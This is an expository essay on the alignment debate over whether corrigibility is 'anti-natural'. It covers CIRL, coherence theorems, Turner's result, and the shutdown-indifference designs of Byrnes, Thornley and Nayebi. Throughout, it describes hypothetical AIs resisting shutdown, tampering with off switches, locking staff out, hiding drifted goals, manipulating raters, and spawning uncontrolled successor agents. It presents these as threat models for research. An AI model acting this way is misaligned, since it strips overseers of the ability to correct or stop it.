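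Soares agreed that CIRL did not address the problem that corrigibility was meant to solve. He restated CIRL as the claim that an AI can do about as much good by optimizing a range of possible goals as by optimizing goodness itself, provided that it can eventually identify goodness within that range through observation. He called this "somewhat tangential to corrigibility".

Yudkowsky's reply is a good objection to using CIRL as an example of an AI design that tolerates its makers' mistakes. The hospital AI with only two possible goals is no help to its staff once it has settled on one. But the reply explains less about the period before that. A CIRL agent with a wrong prior may accept many corrections while it is still uncertain, and its makers could use that time to find their error. How much time they would have depends on how quickly the agent learns and whether it hides its conclusions.

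Yudkowsky also argued that an agent can coherently be uncertain about its utility function and update it from observation. Such an agent doesn't go round in circles or make foolish bets, "so, of course", he said, the approach is inherently antithetical to corrigibility. This isn't separate evidence for his view, because the conclusion follows only if one already assumes that coherence and corrigibility conflict.

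### Surviving mistakes and learning what is good

On 7 November, Shah separated the two purposes of corrigibility. He granted that CIRL does not help people survive a mistake in how they built an AI, but maintained that in principle it does help an AI find out what is good, which he called "dialing in on goodness".

He listed three things that a CIRL agent does without separate training: it asks relevant questions, acts conservatively while it is unsure what is good, and does things that are clearly good while it waits to learn the details. He contrasted this with reward modelling, in which developers train one system to predict people's ratings and another to score well by those predictions. Developers could also use reward modelling to teach an AI to ask questions, by rating questions highly, but the AI would be copying a behaviour that people already wanted. In CIRL, the behaviour follows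 from maximizing the objective.

Ngo wasn't persuaded that the objective should be called goodness. An alien who didn't know the designers' intentions might read the algorithm and conclude that it extrapolates the unintended consequences of people's behaviour. Ngo then applied Shah's list to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft. AlphaStar chooses which scouts to send out to learn more about what would win the game. While it is unsure, it is cautious and makes moves that are good in almost any case, but nobody would describe this as deferring to the other player.

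Ngo said that the difference between AlphaStar's uncertainty about facts and a CIRL agent's uncertainty about its goal was only one of wording. A hospital AI that is unsure whether its goal is a short list or healthy patients would make the same choices if it were certain that its goal was to give the staff what they want, but unsure which of the two they wanted. Shah agreed, and said he had proved this equivalence in one of his papers. But he didn't see how it counted against his view, because the same is true of anything that reasons about a quantity it cares about and is unsure of.

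Shah claimed only that the three behaviours are compatible with expected utility maximization, and Ngo's comparison doesn't refute that. But it does show how little deference the behaviours involve. A CIRL agent treats the human as a source of information, much as an AI that controls the heating treats a thermometer. Such an AI would consult the thermometer while it was useful, and ignore it after finding a better way to measure the temperature.

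Soares thought that having an AI learn what is good was a fine part of the solution, and said it had long been MIRI's plan. The AI's makers would tell it that they were trying to achieve something hard to name and ask it to help, instead of giving it a list of good things. He suspected that people at MIRI were irritated because others presented CIRL as a reason to stop worrying about corrigibility, when it didn't address that problem. He thought most of the difficulty was in getting a powerful mind to aim at anything its makers chose, including a prior over goals. He also strongly advised against having an early AGI pursue humanity's extrapolated wishes.

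Yudkowsky didn't find Shah's distinction between the two purposes especially useful. He listed four things that developers might try:

- training an AI to have little impact on the world
- changing its search so that it doesn't look for the best plan as hard as it can
- training it on simple, safe instructions in the hope that it would follow dangerous ones safely
- checking whether its internal activity had gone outside the range seen in training

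One could say that only the first and third refine a target, or that all four do, since the other two keep people alive while they refine it. He saw no fundamental difference. The distinction still helps in judging CIRL, because without it Shah and Yudkowsky spent an evening disagreeing about two different claims.

By the end of the day, they agreed that an AI could learn what is good and maximize expected utility at the same time, which was the claim Shah cared about. Shah explained that he had brought up CIRL to show that corrigibility did not conflict with expected utility maximization, but had then realized that he was mistaken about what "corrigibility" meant. Yudkowsky said that expected utility maximization does not rule out updating a prior over utility functions, though such updating is hard for other reasons. He added that he would have noticed any simple conflict in 2001, when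 he wrote down an early version of the idea, called "external reference semantics". Ngo thought that everyone agreed on this point, and Shah and Soares confirmed it.

### Could a person help aliens corrigibly?

Yudkowsky had said that a plan can be dangerous even if the AI that wrote it never carries it out. Shah also asked whether this meant that he or Yudkowsky, with enough extra intelligence, would be unable to write a plan for helping an alien civilization that left the aliens free to correct it. He found that prediction strange but couldn't see how Yudkowsky could avoid making it.

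Soares replied that he could help the aliens but would not be motivated to. Shah concluded that the danger must come from a badly motivated planner, and asked why it should be so hard to make a well-motivated one that takes a goal and produces a plan for achieving it corrigibly. In the largest concession in the dialogue, Soares agreed that a powerful optimizer that only wrote corrigible plans for whatever goal it was given would mostly solve the problem, though some cleaning up might remain. But he thought the hard part was aiming the optimizer, and that doing so would already take most of the work of alignment.

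Yudkowsky gave a similar answer, using the example of aliens from one of his stories who eat their own babies. He said he knew what it would mean to help them corrigibly, and could do it if some outside power offered him a large enough reward. Otherwise he wouldn't want to, because he would prefer a universe in which they didn't eat babies.

Shah replied on 8 November that he had misunderstood Yudkowsky's earlier point about plans. He had thought Yudkowsky meant that any plan for building nanosystems was dangerous, whoever wrote it, which seemed plainly false if the planner was well motivated. He now understood Yudkowsky to mean that reading a plan adds no safety, because a hostile superintelligence would choose one that looked convincing and still killed everyone. He also no longer believed that Yudkowsky considered goal learning incompatible with expected utility. He thought Yudkowsky expected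 goal learning to fail, like most other proposals, because nobody knew how to give a superintelligence the right target.

These answers clarify what "anti-natural" can mean. Skill at planning doesn't prevent a mind from writing corrigible plans, and a better planner could presumably write better ones, so the conflict has to lie in what the planner wants. Yudkowsky's example also shows why skill and good behaviour are not enough. Someone who serves the baby-eaters for a reward will do so only while that is the best way to get it, whereas a corrigible helper would have to keep accepting correction without a reward. Soares's concession implies that such a helper would be nearly all anyone needed, but not that anyone could build one.

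### Shah's objection to their confidence

Even after the misunderstandings were cleared up, Shah was still puzzled by how sure Yudkowsky and Soares were. For each part of their argument, he usually agreed that people would have to solve the problem to guarantee safety, but not that they would almost certainly die without a solution. He said an uncharitable reader might accuse them of a "Murphy bias", the assumption that the worst will happen unless someone has an ironclad argument that it won't, though he didn't believe this himself.

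Shah had tried to construct similarly strong arguments for catastrophe and had mostly failed. He argued that although human values are complicated, a superintelligence will certainly know them, and getting it to pursue them might not take much more information. Training an AI on safe cases may amount to hoping that it will behave well in dangerous ones, but it might do so. Many people would also be trying to prevent a disaster. Shah accepted that survival by such routes would involve luck and not reflect well on civilization, but he didn't think it was improbable enough to call a miracle.

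Yudkowsky replied that people tend to be too optimistic. In psychological experiments, the outcomes people say they expect look just like their best case, and reality usually turns out worse than their worst case. He said that a rocket will explode unless its builders control every part of it, because the forces in it are large compared with the strength of its materials, and that the first few usually explode anyway. Engineers who are wrong about a rocket rarely find that it flies better than they expected. Normally, he said, people start out hopeful, fail, and become wiser for the next attempt. But the first failure with a superintelligence would kill everyone, so he was trying to start out as pessimistic as experience would otherwise have made him.

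Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would become more pessimistic as they watched their ideas fail. He withdrew the offer when he realized the failure Yudkowsky had in mind was the end of the world. Soares put the optimists' view more sympathetically. He took them to be saying that it wasn't obvious alignment would be one of the hard cases, since many things turn out to be easy and people soon stop noticing them.

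The comparison with rockets is a good reason to expect the first serious attempts to go wrong. It doesn't show that people will learn too little from weaker systems to avoid a fatal error, and Shah suggested that this might be the real disagreement. He said it was clearly true that if people built an unaligned superintelligence they couldn't control, they would die. He distinguished this from the claim that people could learn little about that situation from anything they tried on controllable systems. He could see reasons to believe the second claim, since weaker systems might lack the core of general intelligence or might behave well only until they could safely stop, and rapid progress might leave little time to study the last safe ones. But he mostly rejected it, and thought that if Yudkowsky believed it, that would explain much of Yudkowsky's confidence.

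Yudkowsky's position was more moderate than the one Shah described. He said that early failures do teach people something. The researchers who hoped to make great progress on AI in one summer at Dartmouth College in the 1950s learned that the problem was harder than they had thought, though they didn't learn how to build an AGI in 1957. This position makes near-certainty harder to justify, because the outcome then depends on how much people learn and how long they have.

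Others have raised the same objection. In a discussion titled *I'm sure Eliezer has written about this previously*, a commenter accepted that the belief in anti-naturality might rest on failed attempts to solve the problem, but thought the visible work was tiny compared with what a serious effort would involve. In September 2025 Raemon, who compiled *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, called the confidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book "pretty weird" and wished the book had admitted this. Raemon thought readers could be much less sure that alignment was difficult and still conclude that building a superintelligence now would be reckless.

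### Why would the AI have the wrong goal?

When Shah and Yudkowsky talked again on 13 November, Shah wanted a concrete story of how an AI that learned from people's judgments in safe situations would come to pursue a bad goal in dangerous ones. Yudkowsky could invent details but said that nobody could predict the actual goal in advance, much as nobody could have worked out what humans would be like from knowing that evolution selects for genetic fitness. Shah accepted that the lack of a good story did not make such an AI safe.

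He doubted that the goal would be so far off. A future AGI would already understand human concepts from its earlier training, he said, and it wouldn't be so shocking if further training connected its motives to the right ones. But he was relatively optimistic for a different reason, namely that he did not believe an AGI had to be so coherent that corrigibility couldn't work. He offered to discuss this, but the conversation moved on to whether people could use AIs to supervise other AIs, and they never returned to it. What they had agreed about CIRL did not settle the question.

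The next day Shah complained that the argument seemed circular. Whenever he asked why a capable AI would have a misaligned goal, he was told that the deep patterns of thought behind its abilities would lead it to remove humans who stood in the way of its goal. This assumed that the goal was already misaligned. He could list other reasons to expect a bad goal, such as that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good, or that an AI with a bad goal might behave well until it could take over. He asked which of them Yudkowsky was relying on.

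Yudkowsky answered three months later, on 21 February 2022, because he was unhappy to see the series end with a major question open. He gave two kinds of reasons. One was that an AI's abilities would carry over to new situations much further than its good behaviour would, a claim that became central to "AGI Ruin". The other was that people cannot show an AI their real goal accurately. Suppose people watch videos of events and rate how desirable they are. Their ratings contain systematic errors, such as those caused by people treating gains and losses differently. An AI that perfectly learns what produces the ratings will learn these errors too. It will correctly conclude that it can get higher ratings by manipulating the raters or seizing control of the signal.

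CIRL is meant to avoid this by having the robot treat what people do as evidence of a goal rather than as the goal itself. But the robot then needs to know how people make mistakes. If a nurse always takes the stairs, she may like the exercise, or she may wrongly believe the lift is slow. Both explanations fit her behaviour, and a robot that assumes the wrong one will misread her goal however long it watches her. Yudkowsky said he was the first to suggest that an AI should learn the true goal behind faulty feedback, and that he had never found a reliable way to do it.

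His second reason gives strong grounds to expect errors in any goal that an AI learns from people. It explains why people would need a corrigible AI, but not why a corrigible AI would be harder to build than any other kind. MIRI published the log a week later, without a reply from Shah.

### Shah's later view of shutdown

Some time between June 2024 and May 2025, Shah returned to the subject in a comment thread with Simon Skade, who was training himself to do alignment research. Shah still felt that CIRL should "cast some doubt" on the claim that corrigibility is anti-natural, because a CIRL program could plan coherently and, in the short run, accept many kinds of correction, learn people's preferences and hand over resources when asked. He added that this wasn't the main reason for his own view.

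Skade answered that the AI would accept corrections only until it was about as capable as a very smart human. After that, if people tried to shut it down because they feared something that wasn't going to happen, it could decide that the shutdown was not in their real interests and keep running. If its goal had drifted, it would probably notice before they did and hide this from them. Skade argued that MIRI had wanted a separate and fairly simple part of the AI that would keep it correctable even when the rest had gone wrong. CIRL has no such part, since it only updates the AI's beliefs about a goal that stays fixed.

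Shah thought this treated intelligence as a single quantity. He argued that deference depends on whether people have information the AI lacks, which they might even if it is much smarter. He gave the example of a parent who accidentally hurts a child and stops when the child cries. Skade replied that parents also overrule their children when they think they know better, and that a superhuman AI would be better at guessing people's interests than parents are at guessing a child's. Both points follow from the off-switch game. A parent learns something new from a cry of pain and so responds to it, but a child's objection to a vaccination gives the parent no information that would change the decision. Skade accepted that an AI could be superhuman in a narrow field and still let people switch it off because it trusted their judgment on wider questions, but doubted that such an AI could help much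 with the hardest parts of making AI safe.

In the same thread, Shah called it "pretty plausible that shutdown corrigibility is especially anti-natural". He noted that most CIRL agents would lack shutdown corrigibility even at an early stage. This is easy to miss in the off-switch game, because a robot that gives up its action there can only be off. A real AI could drop the plan its makers disliked and do something else. If it expected even a small benefit from that, it would rather take their advice than let them shut it down.

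Shah therefore conceded more about the off switch than about corrigibility as a whole. *Simplifying Corrigibility* similarly distinguishes between parts of corrigibility. It applies the word "anti-natural" only to not resisting a change to one's goals, on the grounds that a ranking of end states cannot straightforwardly express this. It argues that getting an AI to build corrigible helpers is not anti-natural in this sense, so the AI's makers could simply include that among its goals.

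## Must an effective agent care only about outcomes?

An AI that ranks only end states has no reason to care whether people could have stopped it along the way. If every effective agent had to choose like this, good planning and corrigibility would conflict mathematically. Yudkowsky seemed to mean something like this when he said that corrigibility runs counter to coherence. People who make this argument often cite theorems about coherent choice, but those theorems rely on additional assumptions, and their conclusions are too weak to support the argument.

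### What the theorems assume

The best known of them comes from John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It is about an agent that chooses between lotteries, each of which gives every possible outcome a probability. There is a utility function whose expected value the agent always maximizes if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
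2. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, so mixing in the same third lottery makes no difference.
4. Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

The theorem doesn't explain why an agent would obey the axioms. To explain that, people use money pumps, losing series of trades like the one with the oranges and apples. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, retells one of Yudkowsky's examples in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, a December 2021 reply to the Ngo dialogue. A customer with a pineapple pizza pays a cent to swap it for a mushroom one, then pays another cent to swap back. After a hundred rounds, the customer has the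 same pizza and is two dollars poorer.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) reconstructed the argument that AI researchers had built on such examples. Its first premise is that, according to certain theorems, any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The second premise is that advanced AIs won't follow dominated strategies. The conclusion is that advanced AIs will maximize expected utility, and people usually add that they will therefore resist being shut down.

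Thornley objects that no theorem proves what the first premise requires. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. "Dutch book" arguments show that some agents will accept bets that are certain to lose, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments connect preferences with losses, but only by assuming things about how the agent will behave during the trades. An argument can be good without being a theorem, so this doesn't settle whether coherence and corrigibility conflict, but anyone who says they do has to defend those assumptions.

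### Coherent about what?

Swapping pizzas is self-defeating only if the customer cares which pizza ends up on the table. Byrnes imagined a customer who doesn't care about pizza but enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. That customer may be happy to pay two dollars for two hundred trips.

Shah had made the point in general form in 2018, three years before he debated Yudkowsky. Take any agent at all, and write *h* for everything that has happened so far and *a* for its next action. Then define:

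U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

The agent gets the highest possible score at every step, so it maximizes this function whatever it does. This is true of a robot that only twitches and of one that shuts down whenever someone asks. If an outcome can be a whole history, coherence rules out no behaviour and so cannot rule out corrigibility. Shah did not conclude that AI would be safe, because he thought people probably would build AIs that pursue goals. But he considered this a separate premise that did not follow from the theorems. Ngo had examined the dispute in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), well before his own debate with Yudkowsky. He found Shah broadly correct but thought the issue was more complex than Shah had made out.

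MIRI's side answers that the theorems matter for systems that do difficult work in the world. Training usually grades an AI by later outcomes, and an AI that goes in circles will get worse grades than one that doesn't. Evolution selected animals in much the same way, which is why most of them behave as if they had fairly consistent desires. This kind of training wouldn't produce an AI with a utility function that favors going in circles, even though someone can always write one down.

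This reply works for the pizza example, but it relies on a premise about training, which is what Shah had asked for, and it covers only behaviour that training penalises. If developers also grade how an AI gets its results, the same pressure could favour an AI that lets people interrupt it.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended a middle position against Shah, in which coherence pushes AIs towards pursuing goals without guaranteeing that they will. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, but says that AIs will probably pursue goals more as they become more coherent. An agent with conflicting goals has a reason to resolve the conflict, but the goals it ends up with depend on the goals it started with. A stable preference for letting people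 stop it contains no conflict, so the agent has no such reason to change it.

### A result about agents that rank only end states

Caring only about outcomes conflicts with corrigibility if outcomes are end states rather than histories. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, was surprised to find no formal analysis of Yudkowsky's claim, so he wrote one in November 2021, *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?* ("VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern).

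Turner's agent acts for ten steps and can finish in one of three states, A, B or C. For the hospital's AI, these might be a short list, a short average wait and healthy patients. At the first step, its makers will correct it, and it will then go wherever the correction sends it, unless it disables correction. If it does, it can go to any of the three. Its reward, R, depends on where it finishes. Turner calls the agent weakly corrigible to a correction if at least one of its best policies leaves correction enabled, and strictly corrigible if all of them do.

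Suppose the makers want to send the agent to A, and the reward for A is the same whether or not they corrected it. Strict corrigibility then requires

R(A) > max(R(A), R(B), R(C))

which is impossible, because R(A) cannot be greater than itself. Weak corrigibility only requires R(A) to be at least as high as the other two. But in that case A was already one of the agent's favourite states, and the makers have sent it somewhere it was happy to go anyway. To accept a correction to any of the three states, even weakly, it must value them all equally, which leaves it with no goal.

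Turner then made the reward depend on whether the makers had corrected the agent. If the agent always gets a higher reward for ending up corrected than uncorrected, it is strictly corrigible. But the same agent will manipulate its makers into correcting it if they otherwise wouldn't. Soares and colleagues had found the same problem when the reward for shutdown was too high.

In a commenter's simpler example, an agent in a hallway is supposed to walk right when a switch is set to R and left when it is set to L. If someone keeps changing the switch, the agent keeps passing the same spot, and no fixed score for each position explains why it sometimes goes right from there and sometimes left. To an observer who sees only its position, the obedient agent looks like the customer swapping pizzas.

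Another commenter objected that Turner's proof works only if the reward depends on the final state rather than the whole path. Turner had himself found a partial remedy, attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. If the agent's makers are about to switch it off, doing nothing would leave it unable to pursue any goal, so preventing the shutdown would be a very large change, which the penalty discourages. Turner said this worked only in a narrow range of situations and was not a solution.

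In May 2023 he added a note calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He had come to think that it confused rewards with goals. In training, a reward is a signal that adjusts a network, and the resulting network need not have the reward as its goal or follow the best possible policy for getting it. This seriously limits the result, which shows what a perfect maximizer of a score for end states would do, but not that training produces one.

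### Wanting a result and wanting people in charge

Byrnes was "tempted to declare" that preferences purely about future states are fundamentally opposed to corrigibility. He meant preferences that depend only on how the world is after a course of action ends, and typically long after. Unlike Yudkowsky, he concluded that an AI should also have other preferences, which can depend on what happens in the meantime.

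He sketched an AI that gives each plan two ratings, one for how well it fits the idea that there will eventually be a lot of paperclips and one for how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. The AI chooses the plan with the best combined rating. The word "remain" is important because an AI that only wanted humans to end up in control could take over, do as it liked, and return control to them at the end.

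The hospital's AI might give three plans the following scores out of ten for how short they make the list by December and for how well the staff stay in control.

| Plan | List | Control | Average with equal weights | Average with 90% of the weight on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the staff out, then hand back control in December | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Keep the switch working and consult the staff | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8.2 |
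| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

With equal weights, the AI does useful work and leaves the switch alone, but it locks the staff out once the list gets more than about 82 percent of the weight. Byrnes did not settle how to combine the ratings, though he suggested elsewhere that the AI might reject any plan that scores below some minimum for control.

He thought such an AI could still invent things, fix its own code and carry out long plans without supervision. Humans care about more than future states, yet they have built rockets. He accepted that an AI that cared only about paperclips would make more of them, but he saw this as a fact about competition between AIs, not a flaw in the design. The human example shows that mixed preferences are compatible with human levels of achievement. It is weaker evidence about the superhuman engineering MIRI had in mind, where the best plans may be far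 beyond what people could devise.

The AI also has a reason to stay this way as it improves itself. A plan to remove its own concern for human control, or to build a successor without it, would rate very poorly on control, so the AI would reject it. Soares and colleagues' agent was indifferent to its switch, so it accepted an upgrade that broke the switch. Byrnes's AI would reject that upgrade, provided it noticed what the upgrade did. Byrnes admitted that the AI might still change itself by accident.

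An AI might also keep its preference for human control but interpret it differently. Byrnes described two colleagues, Sally and Ahmed, who are both trying to save the rainforest. They have always seemed to share a goal, but they will probably disagree on some strange cases, such as whether it would count to move every tree and animal to another planet, or to destroy the forest and run a perfect simulation of it. Similarly, an AI's idea of human control could match its makers' idea in every ordinary situation and differ in strange ones. Byrnes suggested that the AI should detect when its concepts no longer clearly apply, and then either rate the plan lower or ask someone. He called this a hard and open question.

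Byrnes had the impression that Yudkowsky expected powerful AIs to care purely about future states. A commenter replied that MIRI's own work hadn't been limited to preferences of that kind. The utility functions in the off-switch paper already score the complete history of its three-step model. Byrnes conceded the point about the paper, but still thought that Yudkowsky and Soares were picturing an AI with purely long-term goals rather than a slightly less powerful one that also cared about other things.

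The commenter's point makes the problem harder than Byrnes had suggested. Turner's result shows that scoring end states isn't enough, and the failed off-switch designs show that scoring whole histories may not be enough either. An AI that would rather shut down than keep running after its off switch is pressed may still try to cause or prevent the press, depending on where it ranks histories without one. Another commenter said that such a ranking only requires a press and a shutdown to occur together, whereas people want the press to cause the shutdown. They care about what would happen if they chose differently, which a record of what did happen leaves out. Byrnes replied that the concept he really had in mind would involve such causes and alternatives.

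In a much later exchange under the post, a commenter complained that the proposal was too vague to criticize. The commenter argued that if "the humans remain in control" is a coherent idea, its defender should be able to write it down mathematically for a toy world, as MIRI had tried to do. The commenter also suspected that an AI could take many small steps, none of them obviously unhelpful, that together left people powerless, and that giving control enough weight to prevent this might make the AI useless. Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to formalize fuzzy concepts that extend over time, but that human brains plainly use them. An example is "going to the football game", which covers the journey and the match as well as the result. He said he was rebutting the claim that this line of research was doomed, not offering a plan that would work. He was also somewhat more sceptical about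 the research than two years earlier.

His sketch succeeds as a rebuttal because it describes a planner that uses long-term consequences, has a reason to protect its makers' control, and doesn't obviously lose that reason when it improves itself. It does not show that this combination would hold under a very powerful search for plans, which is the case Yudkowsky cared about.

Yudkowsky briefly discussed this kind of proposal in 2018, in a comment on Christiano's research. He called deference anti-natural mainly because, in his view, almost any detailed way of thinking converges on not deferring. As a lesser reason, he said that categories of behaviour that don't reduce to utility functions are hard to make "robustly scalable". This implies that a concern for human control would fail as the AI became more capable, but doesn't explain how. The later commenter under Byrnes's post suggested a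 mechanism, in which the parts of an AI that care about the world exploit the parts that don't, as a trader exploits the pizza customer. That would work against a concern for control that contradicts itself from one day to the next, but not against a consistent one.

Koen Holtman, another alignment researcher, proposed a method he called counterfactual planning, in which the AI works out which action would have the best consequences in an imaginary world and then takes that action in the real one. If the off switch has no effect in the imaginary world, the AI gains nothing there by stopping people from using it. It also gains nothing by repairing the switch, so its makers need another way to keep it working. Holtman said that whether his AIs count as consequentialist depends on the definition. They choose actions by their results, but not by the results they expect in the real world.

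### An agent with gaps in its preferences

Thornley proposed giving up the completeness axiom. An agent can violate this axiom and still always choose something, because there are two ways of having no preference between two options. Suppose someone is offered two pots with ten dollars in each. If adding a dollar to either pot would make the person prefer that pot, the person was indifferent between them. Now suppose the options are a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The person may have no preference between them, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such a gap does not maximize the expected value of any utility function over those options.

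There is a money pump for agents like this too. An agent with the egg swaps it for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg. It then pays a dollar to swap the album back for the same egg, since it doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar either. It ends up with the egg it started with and one dollar less. But its preferences didn't require it to make both trades. Thornley's agent also follows a rule never to choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg, it refuses to buy it back for a dollar and keeps the album.

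He argues that this rule protects the agent against every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and can predict its own later choices. He also points out that the most careful money-pump arguments for the other three axioms, in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, rely on completeness, so an agent with gaps can escape those as well.

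One critic called the rule "coherence with extra steps", because the agent has to know about all its future trades and reason backwards from them. It is unrealistic to assume an agent knows this much. But an agent that loses a dollar because it didn't foresee a trade has made a mistake about the facts, and its preferences may be fine.

Thornley applied the idea to shutdown by proposing an agent with no preference between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The hospital's AI would prefer to remove more names in a six-month run, and likewise in a one-month run, but it would have no preference between any six-month run and any one-month run. It would still do its job well for as long as it was on.

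Real choices involve uncertainty about when a shutdown will come, so he added a principle called timestep dominance. Roughly, the agent rejects an option if some alternative is at least as good for every possible time of shutdown and better for at least one. Suppose that tampering with the switch costs the hospital's AI ten removals but cuts the chance of an early shutdown from 40 percent to 1 percent:

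| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Names removed if it comes | Names removed if it doesn't | Expected removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 40% | 100 | 1,000 | 640 |
| Tamper with it | 1% | 90 | 990 | 981 |

An ordinary maximizer tampers with the switch because tampering has an expected value of 981, compared with 640 for leaving it alone. Thornley's agent compares the two options only for the same shutdown time. Leaving the switch alone gives 100 rather than 90 if shutdown is early, and 1,000 rather than 990 if it is late. Tampering is worse in both cases, so the agent leaves the switch alone, however much longer tampering would have kept it running. It won't give up even a little value to change when it shuts down.

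Harms objected that Thornley's agent may not be a new kind of agent. An outcome can include historical facts, such as which options the agent turned down earlier, and if outcomes are described that way, the agent seems to maximize expected utility after all. Thornley agreed that anyone can redescribe any agent so that it satisfies the axioms, but thought this didn't undermine his proposal, because what matters is whether the agent will accept a loss to avoid a shutdown. This applies Shah's point to a particular design, since a description that fits every agent can't show that this one is dangerous.

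Harms's more practical worry was that in most pairs of options, neither timestep-dominates the other, because one is better if shutdown comes early and the other if it comes late. Thornley would have the agent decide these cases by expected utility, but Harms expected almost any way of deciding them to be catastrophic. He imagined a paperclip-making agent that can build a helper. Writing a helper that accepts shutdown takes 99,000 keystrokes, while writing an ordinary maximizer takes 55,000. The agent writes the maximizer on an unsecured server in Singapore, and by the time anyone notices, the original agent's off switch is useless. Thornley replied that his agent would at least not hide what it had done if hiding it took any effort or resources. That would help only if people were watching closely enough to act in time.

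Harms also argued that an AI can be disastrous without ever resisting shutdown. It might burn the biosphere for fuel, and build factories that can withstand bombs because the best factories are sturdy. Thornley doubted that an agent that didn't actively resist would be likely to cause a catastrophe. He also said that his proposal leaves open what the agent prefers among trajectories of the same length, so developers could train it to be corrigible in Harms's broader sense too and have two lines of defence. This seems the best use of the idea, because having no preference about the time of shutdown removes one reason for an AI to fight people but doesn't make it helpful or careful.

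A theorem about a different design shows that corrigibility doesn't even require giving up completeness. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi gives an agent five separate scores for deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The low-impact score extends Turner's attainable utility preservation. The weights are so far apart that no gain on a lower score can make up for a loss on a higher one. Such weights are possible because the task's reward has an upper limit, and they avoid the problem the hospital's AI had when the list got 90 percent of the weight. Nayebi proves that the agent is exactly corrigible in one round of an off-switch game where neither side knows everything, and gives guarantees for longer games.

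The agent maximizes a weighted sum, so it is a direct counterexample to the claim that any expected-utility maximizer must resist its makers. The theorems apply to an agent built around these five scores. They do not show that ordinary training would produce such an agent, or that a trained network would learn the right concept of deference.

### What training favours

As a mathematical claim, the premise that an effective agent must care only about outcomes is false. If agents can care about whole histories, any behaviour can be coherent, including accepting shutdown. Coherence provably conflicts with accepting shutdown only for agents that care only about end states, and no theorem shows that an effective agent must be one of them.

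A weaker version of the claim survives, and some of MIRI's critics accept it. Byrnes later added to his post that we have very good reasons to expect powerful AIs to act on preferences about the distant future. Like Yudkowsky, he criticized people who think developers don't need AIs with such preferences. He thinks an AI must set and pursue its own intermediate goals to invent new technology or do original research, and that an AI without this ability won't protect people from AIs that have it.

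How developers grade such work then matters a great deal. If they check the hospital's list only in December, the plan that locks the staff out gets 10 and the plan that consults them gets 8. Repeated training of this kind favours the lockout, even if nobody wanted it and the AI began with some concern for the staff. Developers can also grade conduct along the way, but they can mark down a lockout only if they notice it, and a more capable AI will find ways of taking control that are harder to notice. Thornley thought it would not be especially difficult to train agents with lasting gaps in their preferences. One of his critics still thought it highly probable that smart AIs trained by modern methods would end up with coherent preferences in most ways that matter.

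Experiments can test that disagreement. It also leaves "anti-natural" meaning roughly what Harms meant by it, a pressure that grows with competence and that developers have to work against. Its strength depends on how much of an AI's training rewards only results, and on how well developers can see how the AI got them.

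## What did the list of lethalities add?

Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" of June 2022 is a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. After trying several times to write a well-organized version, he published what he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants" rather than publish nothing. Items 21 to 24 cover the subject of the dialogues. In items 23 and 24, he restated the claim that corrigibility is anti-natural. In items 21 and 22, he argued that once an AI's abilities start to carry over to very unfamiliar situations, its good behaviour will not carry over with them. The dialogues had only touched on this argument, but in the list he called it "the central result".

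### From rating emails to building nanosystems

On 6 November 2021, in Shah and Yudkowsky, Shah gave an example of ordinary training in which an AI writes replies to emails and tweets and the user says whether each one is good. He saw no strong reason to think its good behaviour would or wouldn't carry over to building nanosystems. Yudkowsky said this meant training the AI in "weak-safe" domains, where it couldn't do much damage or fool the people rating it, and then using it where it could do both. He thought this was a far bigger jump than from one video game to another, because the AI's thinking would have changed too, and whatever had learned to push its thoughts in a corrigible direction would have to work on kinds of thought it had never encountered.

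Shah replied that unfamiliar conditions don't guarantee failure. A robot trained only on blue cars, for example, isn't necessarily bad at driving red ones. Yudkowsky agreed, noting that humans evolved on the savannah but can work in the vacuum of space. But he wrote, "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail." When Shah asked why he expected this so strongly, Yudkowsky referred him to the laser analogy and to MIRI's failed designs. At that point, the argument depended on the claim that corrigibility is anti-natural and included no separate reason to believe it.

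Earlier that evening, Yudkowsky had described how an AI's planning ability might carry over from games to people. In his example, a larger version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to plan by playing games, plays many video games and reads a large part of the internet. At some point it infers that some of its problems involve the people who produce the text, and it starts to plan around them as it once planned around the Goombas, the simple enemies in Super Mario Bros. Nobody has trained it to manipulate people. Its developers notice but can only suppress the visible signs. Shah thought something like this would happen eventually, though perhaps not so quickly.

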